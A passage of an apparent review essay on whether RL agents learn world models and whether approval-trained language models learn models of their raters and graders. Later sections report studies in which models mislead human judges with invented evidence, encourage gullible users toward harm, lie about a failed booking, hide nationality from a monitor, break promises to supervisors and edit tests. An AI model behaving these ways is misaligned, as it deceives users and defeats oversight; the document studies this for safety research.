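Here g is a goal, r is the reward for arriving in state s′, V is the value of being there, γ is the discount factor, and the sum is over all possible next states. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, uses experience of the environment to adjust the Q-values until the two sides are equal. P-learning keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts P. It needs the agent's policy and the reward function, but no data from the environment.

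An agent's values for a single goal may not be enough to recover its world model. Take a maze with a discount factor of 0.9, where a cell d steps from the goal has a value of 0.9^d. Suppose an action leads to either cell X or cell Y, and both are two steps from the goal. Both cells have a value of 0.81, so we can't use these values to tell which one the action leads to.

| | Value of X | Value of Y | Q-value if the action leads to X | Q-value if it leads to Y |
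|---|---|---|---|---|
| First goal | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Second goal | 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.656 |

For the first goal, the Q-value is 0.729 whether the action leads to X or Y, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The second goal is one step from X and three from Y, so a Q-value of 0.81 for that goal means the action leads to X, and 0.656 means it leads to Y. A Q-value of 0.733, halfway between the two, would mean the action leads to each cell half the time.

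Each goal therefore gives one equation, and each possible next state adds one unknown. If an action can lead to N known states, N − 1 goals are generally enough, because the probabilities must add up to 1. If the action could lead to any state, the proof requires as many goals as there are states. In an environment without chance, one goal is enough if no two states tie as X and Y do, and a little random noise in the rewards removes such ties. Changing the discount factor or the policy generally can't replace extra goals.

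P-learning still produces an answer when there are too few goals. In the simplest version, it starts from a guess about the environment and changes it only as much as needed to match the Q-values, so anything the Q-values don't determine stays as guessed. Researchers could mistake part of their own guess for the agent's knowledge, a risk they also run with powerful probes.

### What P-learning recovered

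Letcher and colleagues trained agents to estimate Q-values and then extracted a model from each. These agents were model-free, unlike those in the experiments on choices. In FourRooms, a grid of four connected rooms, they recovered almost perfect models with one goal when moves were deterministic, four goals when wind could blow the agent off course, and 20 goals when the agent could be teleported.

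In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints tries to touch a target with its fingertip. The agent trained on only four fingertip positions, far fewer than the theory requires. Its Q-values were rather inaccurate, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside this model performed almost optimally in the real environment on three new kinds of goal, including reaching a certain speed, although the original agent had never been rewarded for speed.

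Poor Q-values can yield a model this good possibly because P-learning depends on how values at neighbouring states relate to each other. If all the values are 20% too high, an action far from the goal is still worth 0.9 times the value of the state it leads to, so the equation gives the same next state.

Among Reacher agents with networks of different widths and depths, those that performed better also had more accurate models. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. This helps rule out that P-learning produces good models by itself, since the weak agents' models would then have been good too. But the correlation doesn't show that a better model makes an agent perform better. The agent chooses its actions from the same Q-values that P-learning uses to build the model, so errors in them could make both the actions and the model worse.

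In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to reach four positions and another to reach four speeds. The world models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The researchers suggest that agents with very different goals can learn nearly the same model. However, the models share nearly all their mistakes, and these could come from the extraction method, P-learning. Running it on correct Q-values would show whether the same mistakes appear without an agent.

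P-learning doesn't work on agents that don't learn Q-values, such as the DRC. The theory also doesn't cover environments with hidden states, and nobody has yet tested the method on very large environments.

### Encoding a model and using one

Richens and colleagues describe learning a sufficiently general policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. This means someone with the policy could work out the transition probabilities, but it doesn't show that the agent has worked them out or uses them.

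Suppose the robot at the sticky door chooses its button from a table that lists green for k = 0, 1 and 2, and red for 3 and above. A researcher can infer from the table that the door opens about 30% of the time. But the table doesn't contain the number 0.3, and the robot never calculates with it. The robot couldn't use the table for any other decision, such as whether to try the door or take a longer way round.

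The researchers accept this limit, saying their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Their procedure also recovers the environment's true probabilities, which may differ from what the agent "believes". It can recover the agent's own model if the agent is assumed to act almost optimally according to that model, but this presupposes that the agent has one.

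An agent that can pursue a huge range of goals is unlikely to rely on a lookup table. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions to test. Goals of 51 stages allow 25 attempts at each transition, so the table would need about 50,000 entries for the bets alone, which are a tiny fraction of all possible goals. A network of limited size could save much of this space by storing the transition probabilities and calculating its choices from them. Letcher and colleagues cite research showing that an environment's transition rules can be exponentially simpler to represent than its best Q-values. This makes a stored model more likely, but training may not find the most compact solution.

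Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses a stored model, because its choices alone can't show this. Beckmann and colleagues did this by giving the taxi network a false location. The Sokoban kernels also show where the network stores the effect of a push.

Richens and colleagues warn that such evidence can be circular, because assuming that an agent will respond sensibly to a changed representation means already assuming that it has a causal model. This problem is less serious in the taxi and Sokoban experiments, where researchers measured how often the agents responded sensibly and compared the result with that of random changes.

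An agent's choices can also understate what it has learned. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, an agent with a good world model but poor planning would fail the theorem's test. Likewise, anyone judging Leela only by its final moves would conclude that it never found the solutions it dropped.

Researchers also can't solve this problem by assuming that the agent acts sensibly and looking for a world in which its choices make sense. A robot that keeps walking into a wall would be acting sensibly if the wall were a door. Lu and colleagues prove that whenever an agent fails at a set of goals, there is a false model in which it would have done well at them.

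The two approaches would work best together. Researchers could recover a model-free agent's transition probabilities from its choices, alter the part of its network that seems to store one of them, and repeat the bets. If the agent uses a stored model, the estimate for that transition should change while the others stay about the same. It should also change its route on ordinary goals that depend on that transition, including goals that weren't part of the bets.

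Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks. It shows that an agent can't be good at achieving many long goals without learning how its environment works. But that information could be scattered throughout the policy without any part of the agent using it as a model, and this could be consistent with Brooks's narrower position.

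## Predicting what a policy trained on human approval will learn about people

Some AI safety researchers would like advanced systems to have no model of people. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why with the example of an AI system that designs a transit network for a new city. People judge the design by inspecting it and the arguments and metrics that come with it. If the system has no information about what people approve of, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it has such information, the design may look better than it is. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material, which makes a high score weaker evidence that the student has learned the subject.

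They also worry that a system with an accurate model of human psychology could manipulate people. It could predict which mistakes people will overlook and how they will respond to its behaviour, so a bug in the system could do much more harm. They use "human model" broadly, to include even a network that only predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome.

Kumar and Garrabrant accept that human models are hard to avoid. A transit network is for people, and even an abstract puzzle contains traces of whoever designed it. The Sokoban agents add another difficulty, because they learned part of a model through reward training even though nobody had built one in. If the reward comes from people, an agent may learn a model of people even when it isn't given an explicit one.

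### Where the reward comes from

How much a policy could gain from modelling people depends on how they supply its reward. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a framework in which a person watches the agent and rewards its actions as it goes. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's reward for action a in state s, and it usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Each time the trainer gives a reward h, the agent adjusts Ĥ to reduce the error h − Ĥ(s, a). The agent doesn't add up future rewards, because an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before judging it.

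A TAMER agent's environment therefore has two parts, the task and the trainer, and the trainer is less stable. Knox and Stone suspect that people raise their standards as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) builds a similar idea into its training method by treating feedback as a judgment of how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour. The same action could then earn praise early in training but none later.

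Most chatbots learn in a second way, from a reward model that stands in for human raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People compared pairs of answers, a reward model learned to predict which ones they preferred, and the policy then trained on the reward model's scores. The usual formula for turning the scores r of two answers A and B into a predicted preference is

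P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of one point, for example, means that people should prefer answer A about 73% of the time.

In this arrangement, the reward model takes the place of the board and its rules. The policy receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a score, and then the episode ends, as *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because the whole response counts as a single action. They can also treat each word as an action, but the transitions are then trivial, since the next state is just the text so far plus one more word. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says the main attraction of the bandit view is that the policy doesn't need to explore how its environment works.

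In the third arrangement, feedback covers a whole conversation. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), raters compare complete conversations rather than single replies, so the feedback captures effects that only show up later. For example, a question that seems pointless on its own may make the rest of the conversation much more useful. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes several other methods that optimize entire conversations. The environment now includes a real or simulated user whose replies depend on what the policy has just said. This is the only one of the three arrangements that rewards the policy for a person's later reactions.

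A reward model and TAMER's Ĥ are both explicit models of human judgment, so by Kumar and Garrabrant's definition, both kinds of training involve a human model, whatever the policy learns. But a TAMER agent uses Ĥ to choose every action, while a chatbot normally runs without its reward model after training. Any information about people that the chatbot then uses must be in its own network or in the conversation. Knox and Stone also describe earlier agents that treated human feedback as ordinary reward and had no explicit model of it, such as Cobot, which learned from people in an online social world. Of the agents trained on live feedback, these are the closest to the Sokoban agents.

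### Carrying the conditions over

In the experiments on games, mazes and kitchens, planning or models appeared most clearly under five conditions. The table shows how far each training arrangement meets them.

| Condition | Live reward, as in TAMER | Reward model, one reply | Feedback on a whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many steps count towards the reward | No | No | Yes |
| Varied situations | Often a single trainer | Varied prompts, one fixed judge | Varied users, if training includes them |
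| Memory | Depends on the agent | Only what is in the prompt | The conversation so far |
| Influence over the other party | Yes, but later effects earn nothing | No | Yes |
| Simple responses fail | Depends on the trainer | Often not | More likely |

A world model is most useful in tasks with many steps, where an early action affects later rewards, as in Sokoban. A TAMER agent acts many times but optimizes only the next reward, and a chatbot trained on single replies has no later turn to prepare for. The chatbot may still plan within a reply, which can run to thousands of words, but nobody reacts until the reply is finished.

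Designers of live systems could use a longer horizon, though this has its own problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone tested how heavily an agent should discount future human reward in tasks that end at a goal. People tend to give more praise than criticism, so an agent that counts distant rewards almost fully can earn high reward by going round in circles instead of finishing. Knox and Stone call these loops "positive circuits". An agent can exploit this bias without a sophisticated model of its trainer.

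Varied levels made memorization a poor strategy for the Sokoban agents, and varied partners made it useful for agents in the kitchen game to learn about their partners. When a policy trains on a reward model, the prompts vary widely, but the reward model usually stays fixed, even if it learned from many people. The policy can adapt to it as the landmark agents adapted to familiar partners, by learning habits that earn high scores. Training with many users makes it more useful for the policy to tell them apart.

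Memory allows an agent to use what it learned earlier in an episode. A chatbot can reread the conversation, so a long one gives it a lot of information. Even in single-reply training, the prompt may reveal something about the person who wrote it, such as their age or politics, and the policy can use these clues.

Agents' influence over their partners had the least intuitive effect. In the kitchen game, agents that met many partners but couldn't choose the partners' jobs stored the least about how fast those partners worked. A policy trained on single replies can affect its score but can't change how the reward model scores the next answer. One trained on whole conversations can reassure users, confuse them or get them to reveal what they want, and then benefit in later turns.

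Finally, a policy will learn a model only if simpler responses fail. The agent with a depth camera showed much less sign of a map than the blind one, and a fast cook ignored its partner. With human raters, agreeing with everyone may work well enough that the policy doesn't need to model them.

Feedback on whole conversations therefore meets the most conditions, and single replies scored by a fixed reward model meet the fewest. The conditions come from a handful of small environments, so applying them to people is only an analogy. Nobody has shown that any of them is necessary or that all five together are enough. People can also notice when someone is trying to please them, which nothing in those environments could do.

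### Two kinds of rater

An invented example shows what a policy could gain from learning about its raters, and how little it might need to store about them. Half the raters approve of flattery 90% of the time and plain answers 40% of the time. The other half approve of flattery 20% of the time and plain answers 80% of the time.

If the policy has no information about the rater's type, flattery wins approval 55% of the time and plain answers 60%, so it should always answer plainly. If it can identify the type, it can flatter the first half of raters and answer the second half plainly, which raises its approval rate to 85%, a gain of 25 percentage points.

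Now suppose that a policy can find out a rater's type by asking a question, which uses up one turn and earns nothing. The ratings arrive only after the conversation, so the policy can't learn from them along the way. Over T turns, it expects

0.60 × T approvals if it always answers plainly

0.85 × (T − 1) approvals if it asks first

Plain answers earn more than asking a question in a three-turn conversation (1.80 against 1.70), but asking earns more over four turns (2.55 against 2.40), and its advantage grows with every further turn. Training on single replies would never favour the question, because the episode would end before it earned anything.

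If the policy can see how the rater reacts to each answer, it has another option. It can flatter the rater in its first answer, continue if the rater approves, and switch to plain answers if not. The first answer wins approval 55% of the time, and each later one 76.5% of the time. These are the results for four turns:

| Policy | What it has to store | Average approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer plainly | Which kind of answer does better on average | 2.40 |
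| Ask first, then fit the answers to the type | The rater's type, and the better answer for each type | 2.55 |
| Flatter first, then continue or switch | The rater's first reaction, and what to do after each reaction | 2.85 |
| Read the type from the prompt | Which clues go with which type, and the better answer for each | 3.40 |

None of these policies has to store any of the four approval rates or predict how a rater will react. The policy that flatters first remembers only a single reaction, and it beats the policy that asks a question first unless the conversation lasts eight turns or more. The policy that asks resembles the latent-state agent in the two-step task. Information about people is still valuable with a horizon of one turn if it is free, since the policy that reads the prompt gains 25 points from it immediately.

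A policy with a transition model would store the approval rates, or something equivalent, and use them to choose its actions. A researcher could test for this by changing the mix of raters and telling the policy about the change. If 80% of raters are now the type that likes flattery, flattering everyone wins approval 76% of the time, and asking a question first no longer increases expected approval over a four-turn conversation. A policy that plans would stop asking at once, while one that had only learned to ask first would continue until further training changed the habit.

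The policy may also never learn to ask the question. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) describes a real system close to this example, in which a model with an extra reward for identifying the user's type learned to ask about it in the first turn, while the baseline model didn't.

### The case for a model of people, and two objections

The argument that optimizing human responses will produce models of people starts from those missing 25 points. Training by reward favours anything that helps the policy earn them. With two types of rater and two kinds of answer, a few habits are enough. But real users differ in thousands of ways and ask about all kinds of subjects, so the policy is unlikely to learn a separate habit for each combination, just as an agent with a huge range of goals is unlikely to learn a lookup table. The argument has the same weakness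 in both cases, because training may not find the more compact model.

One objection is that a policy trained on single replies needs only a ranking of answers. Knox and Stone make this point about TAMER's own model of its trainer. The predictions Ĥ can be far from the trainer's true responses H without affecting the agent's choices, as long as

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

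Richens and colleagues' theorem on myopic agents supports the same conclusion, because even perfect one-step choices put no limits on what the transition probabilities could be.

This is a good objection to the claim that one-turn training must produce a transition model of people, but it does less to rule out a representation of the person's present state. The best answer to a question about chest pain depends on whether a frightened patient or a medical student is asking, so the policy can't rank answers well without distinguishing them. It is therefore reasonable to predict that training on single replies will make the policy sensitive to who is asking and what they like, but will do little to reward learning how they would change over a long conversation. Feedback on whole conversations rewards learning both.

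Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, raised another objection in a 2022 essay, arguing that a trained policy does not, in general, try to get reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to a rewarded action, and these need not include any representation of reward. If a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the robot may learn to detect rubbish and pick it up without its network representing the person or their approval. On this view, we can't infer that a chatbot aims at approval from the fact that it was trained on approval.

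Turner's follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, separates two kinds of behaviour that people often confuse. A model that fakes its way past a set of software tests has found an unintended way to do well at the task. A model that pursues reward for its own sake would abandon the task if that earned more reward. Turner thinks nearly all the cases seen so far are of the first kind. According to one reply, Turner is right that current models aren't pure reward optimizers, but some recent ones do try to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what the user meant.

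Turner's argument is about reward and doesn't rule out that a policy models people. A policy could represent a user's mood in detail because doing so helped it write better answers, without representing ratings at all. It could also have habits that please raters without representing moods or ratings. But the argument does imply that even if a policy's only reward is approval and it has a good model of people, we can't infer what it uses the model for from the source of the reward alone.

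### What language models have already learned

The biggest difference from the Sokoban agents is that a chatbot has already learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing before it is trained by reward. The DRC started with random weights, so whatever it came to store about boxes must have come from training by reward. The writing a chatbot learns from includes arguments, apologies, sales pitches and advice columns, so it could easily have learned how people respond to flattery before anyone rewards its answers.

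Training on approval may then create very little new knowledge of people, and may only connect existing knowledge to the choice of answer. In the example with two kinds of rater, a language model might already detect from someone's first message that they want compliments. Reward would only have to strengthen the link between that information and flattery, which is much easier than learning to recognize such people from their ratings.

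This weakens the prediction in both directions. A chatbot could have a detailed model of people even if its training meets none of the five conditions, because it learned the model from text. And a researcher who finds such a model after approval training can't conclude that the reward produced it. They would have to run the same tests on the network before that training and check whether its information about people had become more accurate or gained more influence over the answers. Kumar and Garrabrant expect far fewer human models from a system trained in a computer-generated world than from one trained on human text and video.

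Turner used to think that a policy was unlikely to become a reward-seeker because it would have to discover the idea of reward early in training, before other motives took hold. He now accepts that language models already have the concept when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. The same reasoning applies to thoughts about raters.

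### Reducing the incentive

Designers can weaken some of the conditions by withholding information about users, such as their profiles and earlier conversations, and by training on ratings from people outside the conversation. This gives the policy less to remember and less influence over its raters, but also makes it harder to tailor help to each user. In the example with two kinds of rater, a policy that can't distinguish them wins approval 60% of the time instead of 85%. Some of the lost approval is for flattery, which few people would miss, but a patient tutor who adjusts to each student would lose approval in the same way.

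Another way is to reward results that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as a proof that a program can check. Kumar and Garrabrant would like to see more such work. But somebody has to specify the task completely, and people usually leave out things they care about. Kumar and Garrabrant also admit that it isn't obvious how to use a system that only proves theorems to benefit people more broadly.

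Designers can also shorten the optimization horizon, which even a discount factor does to some extent. In an endless conversation with the two kinds of rater, a policy should never use a turn on the question if its discount factor is below about 0.71 (0.60/0.85), because the later gains count for too little. But a policy that ignored the future would also not ask useful questions or do any other work in a long task whose benefits come later.

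Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some of the foresight. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. MONA keeps an action's immediate reward but replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgment:

r_MONA(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the outcome. The policy can therefore learn to take an action that helps later, but only if the overseer can see why it would.

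In the example, asking a question at the start of a four-turn conversation earns nothing immediately, but an overseer could value it at 0.75, or 0.25 for each of the three remaining turns. A plain answer earns only 0.60, so the policy would ask. If the policy can see reactions, ordinary training gives it an incentive to open with flattery, because the reaction to flattery reveals more about the rater. If an overseer disliked testing people in this way and gave no credit for it, the policy would open with a plain answer and adapt to the reaction. This wins 2.67 approvals over four turns, compared with 2.85 for opening with flattery. The policy would still benefit from remembering what people reveal, but would no longer gain by provoking them to find out what they are like.

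Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings where ordinary training led to multi-step cheating. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but much better on a separate set of good ones. In another, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent with a long horizon used one box to block the camera and scored twice. The MONA agent pushed a single box in, as intended.

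The second experiment is the most relevant to policies that learn about their judges. A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and a second model, the monitor, penalized any mention of it. The first model then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor didn't catch this. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the model's performance dropped sharply. With MONA, the model made about as many good decisions as it could without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities had no effect.

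The policy apparently didn't need a model of its monitor to get past it, even though it behaved as if it had learned what the monitor would miss. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The policy still avoided mentioning nationality and hid it in the tone. They think the policy was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

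MONA works only if the overseer's approval is independent of what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions of a separate, frozen model that read the summary, the policy went back to hiding nationality in it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give flattery as an example, since an answer that agrees with the user can earn its full reward at once. The policy also still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer by making an action look more promising than it is, and a model of the overseer would help with that. A shorter horizon should therefore make us doubt that the policy will carry out long schemes involving people more than it makes us doubt that the policy will model them. It doesn't rule out such schemes, because a language model may have picked up these tendencies from its earlier training.

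MONA can reduce an agent's performance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, where they think better monitoring is usually enough. In a version of the camera task with a poor overseer, the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed at all, and lengthening it further brought back the cheating. They cite Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 as an example of what would be lost under MONA. The move looked like a blunder to the best human players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent that depends on an overseer's approval would be unlikely to learn such a move, because nobody watching would have approved of it.

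## Testing policies trained on approval for models of their judges

Many language models have had training that could teach them about their judges, but few studies provide evidence on whether it did. The judges in those studies are people, language models playing users, or automated graders such as software tests. A result for one kind of judge may not hold for another, because people get tired and take shortcuts, while a test suite misses whatever its author forgot to test.

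### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

Having people score every answer during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments and a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they gave the reward when a program passed the problem's two simplest tests, since a pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

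The researchers then had 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judge the models' work from before and after this training, without saying which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students ten, and both earned more for correct verdicts. Training raised approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. Among problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted many more of the later answers:

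| Reward used in training | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model for arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model backed its wrong answers with more believable invented evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

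The reward alone can explain the programs, even if the model learned nothing about how people check its work. The model had no contact with these people. If passing two simple tests earns full reward, training favours programs that handle simple inputs and fail on difficult ones, and writing such programs requires no information about people. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

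Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model built to write flawed code. It did little better than chance on their own models. The models may have had no internal signal that their answers were wrong, or the probe may have missed it. The probe was designed to detect deception, so the result doesn't show whether the models had information about the evaluators.

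### Simulated users who reward bad advice

A chatbot can learn to treat its users differently if some of them reward bad behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the chatbot they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most users preferred sound advice, but "gameable" users gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to do it.

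Each conversation started with a description of the user, which made gameable users seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot and other users seem independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while behaving appropriately with the vast majority. The exact descriptions didn't matter much, since the chatbot still learned to target gameable users when the researchers stopped telling it that those users were gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

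We would expect single-reply training to produce this sensitivity to users when the prompt contains clues. A habit for each type of user would be enough to produce it. The judge may also have been unusually easy to please, because the ratings came from another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking. Random variation could have produced this behavior, even though it looks like a plan based on how users react. A chatbot that happens to raise doubts about a trip, and gets a good rating, will raise them more often.

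Williams and colleagues also tested longer conversations. They trained over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. But the longer training was unstable, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of a longer horizon. They also point out that paid raters are harder to target than users, since a model usually has no information about which rater will score it.

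When the researchers let the trained chatbot reason before it answered, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, later found something similar with an automated judge. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to follow a set of written rules, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. The model argued before 92% of its harmful answers that its rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the same model without the training on rules. So a model's stated reasons for an answer are a poor guide to what it has learned about its judge.

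### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Changing the information a model has about its judge is a better way to find out whether the model uses it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research did this with automated graders in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

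Ordinary tests can't distinguish a model that serves its users from one that serves its grader, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt isn't enough either, because a capable model may treat the statement as false or as part of a test. One model sided with the users because it reasoned that graders would reward it for doing so.

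Højmark and colleagues instead changed the beliefs through training. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers programs that build a list with a comprehension, which is a single expression, while users prefer a step-by-step loop. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Neither set shows an AI system acting on anyone's preference, so the model has no such behaviour to imitate.

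Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

The gap is positive when the model favors the grader, negative when it favors the users, and near zero when it ignores both.

The documents have to describe the two parties as having opposing preferences. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that the others shared it. A model that cared only about its users might then have written comprehensions because it inferred from the grader's preference that users would like them too.

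To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap favoured the party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to weak training and partly to the original model, which already leaned that way. Comparing the gap across versions of a model is therefore more informative than looking at the gap for any one version.

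### Broken promises during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from the reinforcement learning of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The models' preference for the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, increased from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. Their preferences among the other parties changed much less, so the later checkpoints weren't simply more obedient to any document they read. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain in the other two.

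The researchers then replaced programming style with something more serious. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
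|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second at the early checkpoint, and about 68 times as high at the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, also showed a small difference early and a large one late.

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any of the documents, so they didn't make it dishonest. Only learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because both made honesty more prominent.

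In one transcript, the late checkpoint considers admitting that it can't finish. It predicts that the tests would then fail and the grader would mark the attempt as a failure, so it makes the promise and breaks it. This is planning in much the sense that Bush and colleagues required. However, the researchers selected the transcript, and written reasoning may not reflect what determined the choice. In separate tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints reasoned about graders in about 30% of transcripts.

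Training that rewards cheating has a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit tests.

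These experiments come close to the interventions on Sokoban agents, since the researchers changed one piece of information and the behaviour changed as predicted. But they did so by further training, which could have altered other things in the network, and they supplied the belief themselves. The study shows that models use beliefs about what a grader rewards, and that o3 relied on them more as training went on. It doesn't show how a model would acquire such beliefs without the documents, and o3 had presumably read about graders long before a grader scored its work.

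There are other reasons not to apply the result directly to people. The graders were automated, most of the tasks were short programming tasks, and the trend over training comes from a single run. Failing to find reward-seeking in another model would also be hard to interpret, because models sometimes don't recall the documents during a task even when they can answer questions about them.

The late checkpoint is relevant to Turner's argument that reward need not become a policy's target. Its behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, even when its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. The method can't show whether the checkpoint valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

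### Following grader awareness through training

No published study appears to have measured what a network represents about its human judges before and after reinforcement learning on their approval. The closest work concerns automated graders and is in Anthropic's June 2026 system card, or safety report, for its language model Claude Mythos 5. The researchers examined snapshots from the training of a somewhat different version of the model.

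They used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a network's internal activity into short English descriptions, at 50 random points in each programming transcript and looked for descriptions that mentioned grading. Most of these only indicated that a grader existed, but some concerned how an action would look to the grader. The model rarely wrote any of this down. In environments where its graders were easiest to exploit, both kinds of description became more common as training continued.

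The tool can produce unfounded results, so the researchers compared its results with simple probes. The probes gave higher scores to the transcripts the tool had flagged, which makes it less likely that the whole pattern was an artifact of the tool.

Anthropic's researchers also suppressed the activity associated with grading. The model then less often described small decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct or announced that it was following instructions, and its reward for behaviour fell. The network therefore uses information about being graded, but suppressing it mostly changed how the model presented its work, and its solutions stayed much the same. Signs of grader awareness were rare in transcripts from everyday use inside the company.

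This work combines decoding, intervention and comparison across training, so it is the closest match to the Sokoban research. However, it measures how often the model's activity relates to a grader, not how accurately the model represents a particular grader. A model could think about a grader more often and still represent it very poorly. In addition, the graders that reward this behaviour are other language models, which a model may find easier to anticipate than people.

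### Probes for feedback and for users

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for traces of human preferences inside trained networks. The researchers trained language models on human preferences and used sparse autoencoders to break the models' internal activity into simpler features. They then trained probes on those features to predict the feedback that the training implied. To check the probes, they compared the features the probes relied on with those that GPT-4 judged relevant to the training.

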